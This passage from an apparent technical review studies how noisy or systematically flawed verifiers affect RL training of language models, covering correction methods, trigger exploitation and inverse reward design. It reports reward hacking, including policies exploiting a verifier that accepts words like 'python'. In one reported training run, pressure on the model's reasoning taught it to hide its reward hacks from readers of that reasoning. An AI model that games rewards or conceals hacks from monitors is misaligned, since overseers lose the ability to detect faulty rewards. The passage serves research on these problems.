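This works only if the agent observes the true reward level more often than any other. For a two-level reward, both error rates must be below one half, which is stricter than requiring a positive J. Rad and colleagues' model still learned when the verifier rejected 70 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, but with that verifier a perfectly trained critic would label every answer wrong. The critic also has to generalise across similar states and actions, which may be easy in a simulated control task. For a language model's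 answers to maths problems, it would have to learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, which amounts to training another verifier.

### Corrections for language models

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapted the idea to RLVR in two ways. One of them, backward correction, turns each verdict into an unbiased estimate of the true reward, as Wang and colleagues' earlier method did, and requires both error rates.

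Their forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It gives each answer's contribution to the update a weight, chosen so that the average update points the right way. A weight of ρ⁻ for an accepted answer and ρ⁻ − 1 for a rejected one does this. In the running example, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8:

- right answer: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0
- wrong answer: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.7

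On average, training leaves right answers alone and pushes wrong ones down, which makes the right ones more likely. The average push on a wrong answer is −J, so the false positive rate affects its strength but not its direction. The weights don't involve dividing by J, so they stay moderate when the verifier is poor. Cai and colleagues found that the forward version converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

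To estimate the false negative rate, Gupta and Joshi have a small language model recheck some of the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. They put this share at about 10 percent of rejections. With real verifiers, they report a gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points over the checker alone. They also note that the forward correction failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

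GRPO complicates any correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels both the −ρ⁺ and the 1/J. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that GRPO therefore computes the same advantages from corrected rewards as from uncorrected ones. They avoid this either by using Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, or by dividing by an estimate of the true standard deviation instead of the observed one. To get this estimate, they take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that the errors must have added.

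They first tested the Dr. GRPO version with artificial flips at known rates. These are some of the results, as accuracy on GSM8K or on MATH, a benchmark of harder problems:

| Model and benchmark | False positives, false negatives | Perfect verifier | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 30%, 40% | 74.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
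| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 30%, 40% | 65.7% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

Correction helped in every row, but it's less clear why. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so in Dr. GRPO the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. Uncorrected training would make the same updates if its learning rate were multiplied by 1/J and its KL penalty by J. Common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a uniform change of scale, so the main difference would be the relatively weaker KL penalty in corrected training. With Llama-3.2-1B at the lower error rates, corrected training on faulty verdicts beat training on perfect ones by more than five points. This fits the KL explanation, as it suggests that the settings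 for the perfect verifier weren't the best available. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest instead that the correction acts as a form of regularisation. Comparing corrected training with uncorrected runs at several KL penalty strengths would help to separate the explanations.

They then replaced the artificial flips with real reward models and estimated the error rates from a fifth of the training set. They kept the correct answer for half of these problems and spoiled it for the other half, for instance by changing numbers. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2 percent of the spoiled answers and rejected 39 percent of the correct ones. With it, correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5 to 59.2 percent on GSM8K, the largest gain with a real reward model. The other GSM8K gains with Dr. GRPO were between 2.3 and 4.5 points. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53 percent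 of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

These gains are hard to interpret for two reasons. Deliberately spoiled answers may be easier to catch than a model's own mistakes, so the estimated false positive rates may be too low. The GRPO results also include a check on how much the scores vary by chance. In one set of runs, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the rewards but still divided by the standard deviation as usual. By their own algebra, the correction should then have no effect, but accuracy fell from 76.5 to 72.8 percent with one reward model and rose from 72.4 to 73.1 percent with the other. The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points over uncorrected GRPO, which is less than that 3.7-point drop.

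### How much flipping models tolerate

Uncorrected training often does surprisingly well. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and reversed the rewards for a chosen share of the questions. Gupta and Joshi report that with rewards reversed for 40 percent of questions, where J is only 0.2, the model rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent without any reversals. At 50 percent, where J is zero, the model did not learn. Part of the gain may have come from learning to present answers in the expected form, since the starting score was very low, and some Qwen models improve on this benchmark even with random rewards.

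Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. In their main experiment, each group of answers had a probability p of having all its test results reversed, drawn again each time the prompt came up. Without reversals, the model averaged 0.890 over two evaluations late in training. The average stayed within one percentage point of that for p up to 20 percent, and was 1.4 points lower at 25 percent and 2.0 lower at 30 percent. Performance dropped substantially from 40 percent onwards.

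The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At a 20 percent flip rate, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the validation set has only 90 problems. The effect also depends on the measure. At 40 percent, the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt fell from 81.4 to 75.6 percent, but its chance of solving it at least once in sixteen attempts matched the run without flips. The model could apparently still find the solutions, but less reliably. In a small check on graduate-level science questions, with one run per setting, the score rose from 0.540 to a best of 0.600 without flips and 0.603 at 30 percent.

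Reversing every verdict in a group is a mild error. It negates every advantage in the group, so if it happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the true one. This factor equals J, since both error rates are p. Errors that affect answers independently also scramble the order within the group. In a group of eight with an error rate of 10 percent, all the verdicts are correct 90 percent of the time if they flip together, but only 43 percent of the time if they flip independently.

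Flipping each answer's reward separately also does harm on prompts that should produce no update. If all eight answers to a prompt are right and one reward flips, GRPO gives that right answer an advantage of −2.6 and pushes the model away from it, whereas if all eight rewards flip together, the prompt still contributes no update.

The results agree with this arithmetic. Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.900 without flips. At an error rate of 10 percent, it was 0.891 with whole-group flips, 0.864 when answers flipped separately, and 0.854 when individual test results flipped separately. A second model, GLM4 9B, also did worse with separate flips, although most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs. Tests with whole-group flips therefore overstate how much error a model can tolerate when the verifier's errors are independent.

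Real verifiers may be somewhere in between. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, though prompt difficulty may explain part of it.

Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal error rates but could not tell which kind of error is worse. For each group of answers, they made one decision about whether to reject all the right answers and another about whether to accept all the wrong ones. If both happen, the advantages reverse, and if only one happens, all the answers score the same and the group contributes nothing. Swapping the two error rates does not change the probability of either outcome, so false positives and false negatives have the same effect in this design.

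### When a delay becomes a lasting loss

If random errors only slow learning down, more training should make up for them. A limited budget, a KL penalty, or something about the model itself that J does not capture can prevent this.

Most training runs stop after a fixed number of steps. Rad and colleagues trained models at a J of 0.3 that had gained 1.8 to 3.2 points when training ended, compared with 8.0 for the model with a perfect verifier. They leave open whether the gap would eventually close. Their equation implies that closing it would take a long time if the verifier makes false negatives, because the remaining errors then shrink in proportion to 1/t. Reducing them tenfold takes ten times as many steps, compared with about three times as many without false negatives.

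*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether sampling more answers per prompt would close the gap. Accuracy stayed below the level reached by training with correct verdicts, and each increase in sampling helped less. Sampling more answers makes each update less dependent on chance but doesn't lengthen training, so this is an indirect test of the theory. It still shows that one common way of using more computation cannot replace a better verifier.

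When training includes a KL penalty, random errors in the reward can permanently lower accuracy. The reward pulls the policy towards right answers, the penalty pulls it back towards the reference model, and training settles where the two balance. Random errors weaken only the reward's pull, so the balance shifts towards the reference model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that accuracy then settles at a strictly lower level than it would with a perfect verifier, though still above that of the reference model.

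The accuracy lost to verifier errors depends on the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gets 30 percent of answers right and the verifier has a false negative rate of 20 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent. With a penalty weight of 1, which is far higher than usual, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula gives a final accuracy of 64 percent, compared with nearly 100 percent for a perfect verifier. With a weight of 0.1, both verifiers give close to 100 percent. The formula assumes that each round of training fully optimises its objective, which real training does not do, but the loss of accuracy also disappears as the penalty weakens in Rad and colleagues' equation.

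Models also differ in ways that J does not predict. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when they reversed the rewards for 30 percent of questions, even though J was still 0.4. But Llama models are not consistently more fragile than Qwen models. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments on MATH, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points at a J of 0.3, while Qwen3-4B lost 27.4.

Some of this may come from the training set-up. Gupta and Joshi note that El Mansouri and colleagues trained without ratio clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how much one update can change an answer's probability. Restoring it in a short test raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points.

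The theory behind "rate, not fate" describes only the average update. Random errors also make individual updates more erratic, and those updates change parameters that the model uses for other tasks. In one experiment by Cai and colleagues, training on faulty verdicts without correction lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a test of school science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

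## Systematic errors, and when a policy learns to exploit them

Random errors weaken the reward signal in much the same way throughout training, so J gives a fair idea of their effect. When an error is systematic, the policy can learn to use the wording or format that triggers it either more often or less often, which changes the verifier's error rates during training. The damage then depends on which responses training makes more common.

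### Probability times advantage

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study a policy that keeps a score for each possible output and converts the scores into probabilities. In the simplest version, no two outputs share parameters, and following the reward gradient changes the score of an output y at the rate:

π(y) × A(y)

Here π(y) is the probability of the output, and A(y), its advantage, is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The output's influence on the policy update is the product of the two. An excellent output that the policy almost never produces therefore has very little influence, even if the learner computes the gradient exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

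Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average true reward is 0.275 at the start, which gives these pulls:

| Output | Probability | True reward | Pull with true rewards | Pull if the mediocre output scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | +0.036 | +0.048 |
| Mediocre | 0.45 | 0.5 | +0.101 | −0.023 |
| Bad | 0.50 | 0 | −0.138 | −0.025 |

With true rewards, the mediocre output gains about three times as fast as the best one, although its advantage is less than a third as large. Scoring the mediocre output 0 lowers the average reward to 0.05, so only the best output is above average. If the updates continue this way, the best output reaches a probability of 0.9 in about half the time it needs with true rewards.

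Shang and colleagues prove that the extra time the policy spends near the mediocre output grows without limit as the best output's starting probability approaches zero. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre output, whose reward then nearly equals the average, so its advantage almost disappears. The best output still has a large advantage, but it has become so improbable that it has little effect on the policy's updates.

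### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use this rule to sort reward errors by their effect on the true reward during training.

Some errors are benign, meaning they make almost no difference. If the average reward is 0.5 and a worthless answer gets 0.3, the reward is wrong, but the answer still scores below average and training still pushes it down. The exception is when the underrated answer is actually the best one, because training then pushes the policy away from it. Errors on very improbable outputs are also benign, because each output's effect on training is weighted by its probability. The proof of this covers a fixed length of training, and guaranteeing the same result over a longer run requires the outputs to be exponentially rarer.

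Other errors are harmful. A familiar example is giving a bad output a higher reward than the best one, which can lead to reward hacking. A bad output can also do harm when its reward is lower than the best output's. If its reward is above average and it starts out more probable than the best output, the policy may stall on it, just as it stalls on a mediocre output.

An error is beneficial if it makes true reward rise faster, as giving the mediocre output a score of 0 does in the example. To introduce such errors deliberately, a designer would need to know which outputs are mediocre and how likely the policy is to produce them. A reward that helps one model could be useless for another that never produces the best output.

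Shared parameters complicate the classification. When two outputs have similar features, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other, so reinforcing a mediocre answer can move the policy towards the best one. When their features oppose each other, reinforcing the mediocre answer delays learning further and may prevent the policy from ever reaching the best answer. The theory also assumes a single prompt, scores that are linear in the parameters, and exact gradients, and none of these assumptions holds when training a language model.

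Shang and colleagues tested whether the classification still helps by training four small language models with 13 different reward models each, using another reward model to simulate the true reward. The usual measure of a reward model is how often it ranks a better response above a worse one. The researchers adjusted this measure so that it doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the worse response still scored below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than the ordinary one. But its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it is a weak guide to choosing a reward model.

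### When partial credit backfires

Partial credit is a common example of a reward that may draw a policy toward mediocre outputs. Suppose a response is useful only if it meets two requirements. The true reward is then 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise, so giving 0.5 for meeting one is a reward error.

Shang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, using prompts that each included two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. They trained the model with GRPO, either giving partial credit or rewarding it only when it followed both instructions. When the model started out much better at one instruction than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When it was about equally good at both from the start, either reward tended to work well.

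The starting probabilities alone don't determine which reward works better. In some pairs with a large initial difference, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit and failed with the all-or-nothing reward. An all-or-nothing reward also works only if the model occasionally meets both requirements from the start, since otherwise every response scores 0. A designer considering partial credit can at least measure how often the untrained model meets each requirement and how often it meets both.

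### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic errors by deliberately breaking the checker for a task that a program can check perfectly. The task was adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on fresh problems, sampling four responses to each of 64 problems per step, while the perfect checker recorded the true reward in the background. They set the difficulty so that both models began at about 20 percent correct and could reach about 90 percent.

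Each run used one type of error. Some verifiers flipped verdicts at random. Others rejected right answers in a particular format, accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, or accepted any response containing a chosen word. The researchers then tested the trained models on 500 new problems, with 16 responses to each:

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B, correct | OLMo3-7B, correct |
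|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

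The runs fell into three patterns. In a delayed run, the true reward rises more slowly than with a perfect verifier but ends up at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then levels off too low. In a collapse, it eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero. Random errors and rejected formats mostly caused delays, although OLMo was still well behind after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. The systematic false positives caused plateaus and collapses.

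Training plateaus because the verifier ends up accepting nearly every response. With the tolerant verifier, this happened by about step 50. All four responses to a problem then earned the same reward, so GRPO had no training signal and learning stopped.

The plateau scores may also overstate what the models learned. The untrained Qwen model's accuracy rises from 20.6 to 53.3 percent when it samples its words less randomly, so some of the improvement in the table could come from more predictable sampling rather than better arithmetic.

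The models overcame false negatives surprisingly easily. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every response in English, so it initially rejected almost every right answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that misled the language-detection software. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. This is possible only if the verifier accepts right answers in some form. If it rejects every answer to a category of questions, the model can learn nothing from that category.

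### Why one word is worse than another

"Certainly" and "python" triggered the same error, but the models learned different habits from them because training reinforced the whole style of response in which each word usually occurs. For "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly worked through the problem correctly. For "python", they wrote a program and then made up its output because they couldn't run it. On the example above, where the right answer is 79.637, one such response gave about −33.05.

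Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger t. They compute each response's advantage from the perfect checker, then average over the set S of responses that contain the trigger:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all y in S

A positive value means that responses containing the trigger are right more often than the model's other responses. To test how well this predicts the outcome, the researchers trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one run for each. Four of them show the pattern:

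| Phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but "let me verify" did no noticeable harm, while "reason step by" destroyed the model's performance. The model ended up repeating the prompt's instructions without answering.

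Multiplying probability by advantage suggests why. A response earns 1 if it contains the trigger phrase, the right answer, or both. The phrase and the right answer therefore have the same advantage, so the more common one initially grows faster. OLMo starts with about 16 percent right answers, nearly three times the share of responses containing "let me verify". Once most of its answers are right, adding the phrase barely increases its reward. Right answers have a much smaller lead over "reason step by", and the model probably learns to write that phrase more easily than it learns arithmetic.

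If the conditional advantage is positive, the trigger and right answers mostly occur together, and training reinforces both. Even a trigger that starts out rare can then spread over a full training run. Once it appears in nearly every response, the verifier accepts everything and the model reaches a plateau.

Because both factors depend on the model, the same faulty verifier can be harmless for one model and ruinous for another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier that rewarded the word had no effect on it. But a verifier that accepted near misses made this model collapse at most settings, while the other two models plateaued. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them created little pressure to improve.

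The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned a false reward only 80 percent of the time, Qwen started to collapse but recovered somewhat after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, the models stopped exploiting it and training was close to normal. At that rate, a wrong answer containing the word earns an expected reward of only 0.5, which is below the model's average reward once it gets more than half of the problems right.

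Measuring the error rate before training would not have revealed most of this. The verifier that rewarded "python" had a very low false positive rate at the start, so its J was close to 1. Another test halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, to either only answers above the right one or only answers below it. This verifier made fewer errors than the original at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, apparently because it pushed the model's answers in one direction.

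These patterns held in three repeat runs and in a shorter experiment with OLMo3-32B. They all come from one arithmetic task with errors that the researchers added by hand, but naturally flawed verifiers have produced similar results. In a run that Gupta and Joshi describe, with a language model as the judge, 94 percent of the policy's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as an answer. With another judge, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. By contrast, when a set of programming tests let some wrong programs through, this raised the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on new problems, and the errors did not spread over 800 steps.

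Gupta and Joshi consider the lack of a theory of exploitable errors to be the largest gap in this research. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a possible starting point for one. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common.

### Occasional access to a trusted checker

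A perfect checker is sometimes available but takes too many resources to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues tried alternating between a faulty verifier and a perfect one. When they used the perfect checker at one step in ten, runs that had plateaued were only delayed. With the "python" trigger, the model still collapsed, only a little more slowly, and they had to use the perfect checker at every second step to prevent it.

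In most cases the models kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so its steps no longer changed the policy, and all further learning came from the perfect checker's steps. This explains why so little training with the perfect checker is enough to overcome a plateau. During a collapse, the faulty verifier's steps still reinforce bad behavior, which the perfect checker's steps have to reverse.

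A model trained this way may pass an accuracy test and still have habits it learned only because a faulty verifier rewarded them. Some of these habits, such as adding an extra "Certainly", are harmless, but others might not be.

### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

A verifier that compares answers correctly will still give false rewards if the answer key is wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied a particularly damaging kind of wrong key, made from the model's own errors.

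Earlier researchers collected wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to a set of maths problems and used them as training labels. They reported that, on MATH-500, a model trained only on these labels scored within 5 percent of one trained on correct labels, which suggested that whether the labels were correct hardly mattered. But when Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of these labels, eight were right. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and the checking program failed to recognise the form of some correct answers.

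They then rechecked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers it could find for each problem, a program compared the labels with these answers, and GPT-5 judged the labels the program had not matched. People checked samples of these judgments for errors until a final sample of 100 contained none. This removed 16.4 percent of the labels and left 12,769 problems, almost all with labels that were actually wrong.

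Training on this cleaned-up set of wrong labels gave accuracy 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct labels. On problems from two American mathematics competitions, AIME and AMC, accuracy was 10.0 and 8.5 points lower. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

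This was not visible in the training reward, which was 149 percent higher than with correct labels. Zhu and Kang call the process a confirmation bias loop. The wrong labels are answers that the model already tends to give, so it quickly finds them and becomes more confident in them. Shang and colleagues describe these as false rewards for outputs that start with a high probability, where an error has the most effect.

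Their result from training the model on random whole numbers as labels, which it would rarely produce by chance, fits that account less well. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, far worse than when the labels were the model's own mistakes. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be responsible. In a group of 16 responses, a single accidental match gets an advantage of about 3.9, and the data has no correct labels to reinforce right answers.

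The corrections for random errors do not help with labels like these. Zhu and Kang trained on labels that were half wrong and half correct. They tested five modified training algorithms, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which they gave the true error rates. None consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points behind GRPO trained on correct labels.

The forward correction fails with wrong labels because it uses the same weights for every question. If the verifier rejects half of all right answers, the correction gives accepted answers a weight of 0.5 and rejected ones −0.5. With random errors, this points the average update in the right direction. With wrong labels, the errors are all on the mislabelled questions, where the wrong answer in the key always gets 0.5 and the right answer always gets −0.5. The correction would need to reverse the signs on only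 those questions, but they can't be identified from the overall error rates.

Rechecking the data supplies this missing information. Zhu and Kang showed its value with real human errors in BIRD, a set of questions that a model has to translate into database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 training questions, with one researcher proposing the corrections and a second verifying them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original labels than on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not close this gap either. Of everything they tried, only correcting the labels recovered the lost accuracy, and this requires someone who can recognise a right answer.

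### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

These results seem to contradict Plesner and colleagues' *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the conflict by pointing out that Plesner and colleagues reversed verdicts at random, while Zhu and Kang used labels that followed the model's own mistakes.

At low error rates, the papers' results differ less than their titles suggest. With 10 percent errors, Plesner and colleagues' model lost less than a point and Zhu and Kang's lost 1.5 points, averaged over five maths benchmarks. At high error rates, random reversals can even be worse than wrong labels. Reversing half of all verdicts at random leaves no signal. A verifier with a wrong label still rejects most other wrong answers, so a model trained with half of its labels wrong can still learn from the correct half.

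More importantly, longer training can often make up for random errors, but when the labels are wrong in the same way each time, it only reinforces the same wrong answers. If the model can exploit a false positive, further training can make its performance collapse even after it had been improving.

Plesner and colleagues' own experiments with real language models as verifiers show where their conclusion stops applying. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy in these experiments plateaued at a best reward of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier, compared with 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. An imperfect verifier may well be good enough if its errors are unrelated to anything the policy can learn. Checking this requires inspecting the responses the verifier accepts during training, because the policy may not produce the damaging ones early on.

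### Training pressure on the written reasoning

In October 2026, Google reported on a training run in which the reward depended directly on the model's written reasoning, the text where it works through a problem before answering. The reward could therefore depend on what the model wrote about a shortcut as well as on its solution.

If writing about a shortcut can lower the reward, a model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while solution features that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

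Rare outputs have little influence on training, but that gave little protection here because about one hack in nine was already silent at the start. If the features in the solutions are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, silent hacks became about four times as common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The evidence comes from a small existing run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. In this run, the pressure changed what the model wrote without making it hack less, which weakened one of the ways people could notice that the reward is wrong.

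## Inferring the intended reward from a stated reward or from human judgements

Correcting labels by hand, as Zhu and Kang did with their database questions, is rarely practical on a large scale, but people also reveal what they want with less effort, for example when they write a reward function or pick the better of two clips. A learner can treat these reward functions and choices as evidence about the true reward instead of as the goal itself, but it then needs a model of how people get from what they want to what they write or pick. The learner uses this model to rule out mirror worlds, so the inference depends on how accurate the model is.

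### A stated reward as evidence

Designers tend to adjust a reward until the agent behaves well in the settings they have thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore assumes that designers are more likely to state a reward if the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores well under the true reward. In other environments, the stated reward may be weak evidence of what the designers want.

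In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, so her reward doesn't account for lava, and a robot that optimises it may drive straight through lava in a new environment.

Describe a route ξ by its features φ(ξ), such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses, and let its reward be the weighted sum w·φ(ξ). The engineer states weights w̃, while the true weights w* are unknown. Write φ̃ for the average features of the robot's routes when it optimises w̃ in the training environment. The likelihood of her stating w̃ is then:

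P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

w*·φ̃ is the true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces. β measures how good the designer is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she states a reward at random, and when β is large she almost always states the best one available.

To turn this into a probability, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide by a normaliser, which adds up the same expression over every reward she could have stated:

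Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̃′) dw̃′

Here φ̃′ stands for the features that would result from stating w̃′. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate w after seeing the stated reward:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The normaliser Z matters because a choice is informative only in comparison with its alternatives. Suppose the engineer can state only two rewards. One sends the robot around the grass in 10 steps, and the other sends it straight across in 6 steps, 3 of them on grass. One candidate for the true reward subtracts 1 point per step and 2 more for each step on grass, while a second subtracts only the 1 point per step. Both candidates give the detour −10, so without Z they would look equally likely after the engineer states the detour reward. But the short cut scores −12 under the first candidate and −6 under the second. At β = 1, the engineer states the detour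 reward 88 percent of the time if the first candidate is true, and 2 percent of the time if the second is. If the candidates started out equally likely, seeing the engineer state the detour reward raises the probability of the first to 98 percent.

No training route crosses lava, so the lava weight has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as the prior. The robot has learned about grass but is as uncertain about lava as it was before training.

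Computing Z exactly is rarely feasible, because it requires solving a separate planning problem for each reward the engineer might have stated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sum over a random sample of rewards or use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. In the second case, they treat the routes produced by the stated reward as if the engineer had demonstrated them β times.

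### Planning for the worst plausible reward

This uncertainty makes no difference if the robot simply maximises its average reward over the posterior. That is equivalent to planning with the average weights, and the average weight for lava might be zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights wᵢ from the posterior and choose the route whose worst case is best:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of [ min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ) ]

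A more cautious version takes the minimum separately at every step. It was much more robust in their tests, probably because a single sampled reward no longer has to contain the worst case for every terrain.

Both versions depend on where the zero point lies. If all of an option's features are zero, it is worth 0 under every sampled reward, and the robot will choose it unless another option is better under all of them. To avoid this, the researchers measured rewards relative to a reference point. The average of the features from training worked best as that point, so the robot falls back on routes like those it took in training.

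They tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world in which the training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps also had 5 percent lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but its training gave it no reason to avoid lava. In another version, two sensors agreed on every training map, but on the test maps one identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. A reward based on either sensor fits the training maps equally well, so the cautious robot went to a square that both sensors identified as the target.

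In two harder versions, the robot had no lava indicator and saw only 50 numbers per square, whose distribution depended on the terrain. When the designer's reward was a linear function of these numbers, the robot still avoided most of the lava that a robot following the stated reward ran into. When the designer first used a classifier to label the terrain, both robots did worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

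Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generated all the stated rewards themselves, so the Lavaland experiments don't test whether real designers make the kind of errors the likelihood assumes. The likelihood also leaves out consistent biases, and the candidate rewards must include the true one, at least approximately. The robot also avoids anything unfamiliar, even something valuable like the giant pot of gold the paper gives as an example.

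Inverse reward design also assumes that the designers predicted the agent's behaviour reasonably well in the training environment, though it can handle environments they didn't foresee. That assumption fails in CoastRunners. The lagoon was already part of the game in which OpenAI trained its agent, so inverse reward design would treat the agent's circling there as evidence that the designers wanted circling.

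### Asking the designer for more

A stated reward mainly shows which behaviour the designer likes best in training and may leave other preferences unknown. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose user would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the agent picks the $7 nonstop daytime flight. She does not notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, so the agent later books one because it is cheaper.

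In their method, she chooses between two reward functions, one of which would book a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime one. She wants neither flight, but her choice shows how much she minds flying overnight. The method selects each question to be as informative as possible about the true reward. In simulations, as few as five answers to small questions, even randomly chosen ones, led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. However, the simulated users answered according to the same likelihood that the method uses, which is the most favourable case.

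*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a system that proposes environments in which the current reward seems to fail, so that the designer can fix the reward before deployment.

Asking more questions doesn't help if the designer misunderstands the environment. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a person who wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but is wrong about which switch does this. Any reward that looks right to her makes the robot press the wrong switch. They conclude that the agent should infer which states she expects it to reach or avoid, since no single reward is right under both her beliefs and the facts. The example depends on rewarding switch presses. If she could reward reaching the safe state instead, the same reward would be right under both.

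### Learning a reward from comparisons

In preference-based reinforcement learning, nobody writes a reward function. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and a network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a total reward R̂(τ) that accounts for these choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model:

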